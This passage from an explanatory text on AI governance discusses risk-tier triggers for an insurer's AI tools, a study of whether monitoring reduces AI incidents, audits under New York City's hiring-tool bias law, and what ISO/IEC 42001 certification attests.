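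### Moving a use up or down

A company should decide before launch what evidence would move a use to another tier, because afterwards the people who depend on the system will argue for keeping the current tier. These triggers would suit the insurer.

| Direction | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Up | A new purpose, a new group of users or a newly connected tool |
| Up | A fault rate above the agreed threshold |
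| Up | An incident, including a near miss |
| Up, until tests are complete | A major model update |
| Down | The company removes a tool or narrows the purpose |
| Down | A large sample shows fewer faults than the forecast, with the same model and the same kind of work |

The insurer might set a limit of 5% on the share of customer chatbot conversations about whether the insurer will pay for a particular treatment. If the share reached 12% in May, the chatbot would move from the low to the medium tier and get a new review. Until the review was finished, the chatbot would answer such questions with the relevant clause of the policy and the phone number of a person who can confirm the cover. Customers could still use it for everything else.

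The claims summariser could also move to a lower tier. Suppose the developer releases a better version, and the insurer reads 600 summaries of short files without finding a missing fact. If 0.5% of summaries were missing a fact, the chance of finding none in 600 would be only about 5% (0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The insurer can be fairly confident that the true rate is now lower than that, so it moves short files from its high tier to its medium tier and checks them every quarter instead of every month. Handlers should still read the original documents before refusing a claim, because a wrongful refusal would harm the claimant as much as before, even though the evidence shows that mistakes have become less likely.

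The insurer has less freedom with its pricing tool. Under the EU AI Act, the tool remains high-risk however well it performs, because its purpose has not changed. The insurer can relax only the extra checks it chose to add.

Companies and scholars often leave out triggers for moving a use to a lower tier. Xavier, for example, proposes that public bodies review their arrangements every three or six months and cover near misses and model updates in those reviews, but all the automatic triggers in that framework tighten control. The fear of blame that slows approvals probably also discourages managers from lowering a use's tier.

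If uses move up a tier but never down, the review workload gradually grows. Suppose the insurer has 30 high-risk uses and adds five each year. After four years it will have 50. At 40 hours per yearly review, the work grows from 1,200 hours a year to 2,000, which is more than one full-time reviewer can do. She would have to spend less time on every use, including the most dangerous ones.

### Whether monitoring reduces harm

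Mumtaz and colleagues made the most direct attempt to find out whether monitoring works. They started with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and kept the incidents from 2020 to 2026 that concerned the governance of working systems. They excluded deliberate misuse, scams and copyright disputes, which left 480 incidents. They then used software to search the reports and their labels for signs that somebody had met any of nine provisions of the AI Act, NIST's framework and the GDPR. Words such as "recall" or "shutdown" counted as evidence that a company had withdrawn the system.

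The organisation's own monitoring found the problem in only 24 of the 480 cases. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits exposed the rest.

| Who found the problem | Incidents | At least partly met the AI Act's monitoring rule | Moderate or high alignment with NIST's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 24 | 87.5% | 95.8% |
| Somebody outside it | 456 | 5.3% | 58.1% |

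Mumtaz and colleagues project from the 24 cases that if monitoring became normal, compliance with the AI Act could rise from below 10% to above 85%, and alignment with NIST's framework from 60% to over 95%. They caution that these figures are not causal estimates.

That caution is necessary because companies that monitor their systems probably also have more staff, better records and stricter managers, any of which could explain the difference. A careless company that bought the same monitoring software might ignore the alerts. The database also contains only incidents that became public, so the 24 cases exclude faults that companies found and then quietly fixed or hid.

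A more basic problem is that the software coded compliance with the AI Act's monitoring rule partly by how the incident came to light. An organisation that found its own problem therefore scored better on monitoring almost by definition. Even without these faults, 24 cases would give only a rough figure. If they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 96%.

The study also measures compliance, but only as far as news reports mention it. The Act's high-risk rules did not yet apply to any of these incidents, so "non-compliant" here means that the reports contained no sign of a practice the law will later require. The figures do not show that fewer people were hurt. The study found that outsiders exposed 95% of the incidents, which is a good argument for easy complaint channels, although a database built from public reports would probably show something similar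 anyway.

A large insurer could test whether monitoring prevents harm by introducing monthly checks in a randomly chosen half of its claims offices and leaving the others as they are for a year. Independent staff who don't know which offices had the checks would then reread 1,200 refused claims from each half. If they found 48 wrongful refusals without the checks and 24 with them, monitoring would probably have prevented harm, though the insurer should allow for differences between offices. It would have to correct every wrongful refusal it found in either group.

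### What audits and certificates attest

An outside audit seems a natural remedy when companies monitor themselves badly. Since July 2023, New York City has required a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias in certain automated tools that employers use to screen job applicants. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The investigators found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit on its website may therefore be breaking the law, may have judged that its tool falls outside it, or may not use such a tool. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null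 compliance".

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold for discrimination. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio is 0.75, which is below the threshold. The audited tools may be fair, but employers with bad results had a reason to stop using the tool or decide that the law did not cover it, so the published audits are as self-selected as the 24 incidents.

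Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in two years. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool if they don't know it is being used. A stronger law would require every employer above a certain size to declare whether it uses such a tool, and would make failure to declare a breach.

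Certification covers the organisation more than the product. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, describes an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and corrections through which an organisation controls its use of AI. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard, and then checks periodically that it still does.

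| A certificate attests that | It does not attest that |
|---|---|
| The organisation has a process for assessing AI risks | Its assessments are right |
| Named people have responsibility for AI | They have enough time or power |
| It audits itself and corrects the problems it finds | It finds most of its problems |
| The auditors found the system adequate within a stated scope | Products outside that scope had any review |
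| It meets the standard | It complies with the EU AI Act |

The insurer could hold a certificate while its summariser left facts out of 5% of long files, if the insurer had recorded the risk, followed its procedure and accepted the result. A certificate is still useful to a buyer, because a company with no process is unlikely to have reliable records. When the insurer chooses a vendor, it should ask which products the certificate covers and request the fault rates, the latest incident reports and the date a product last changed tier.
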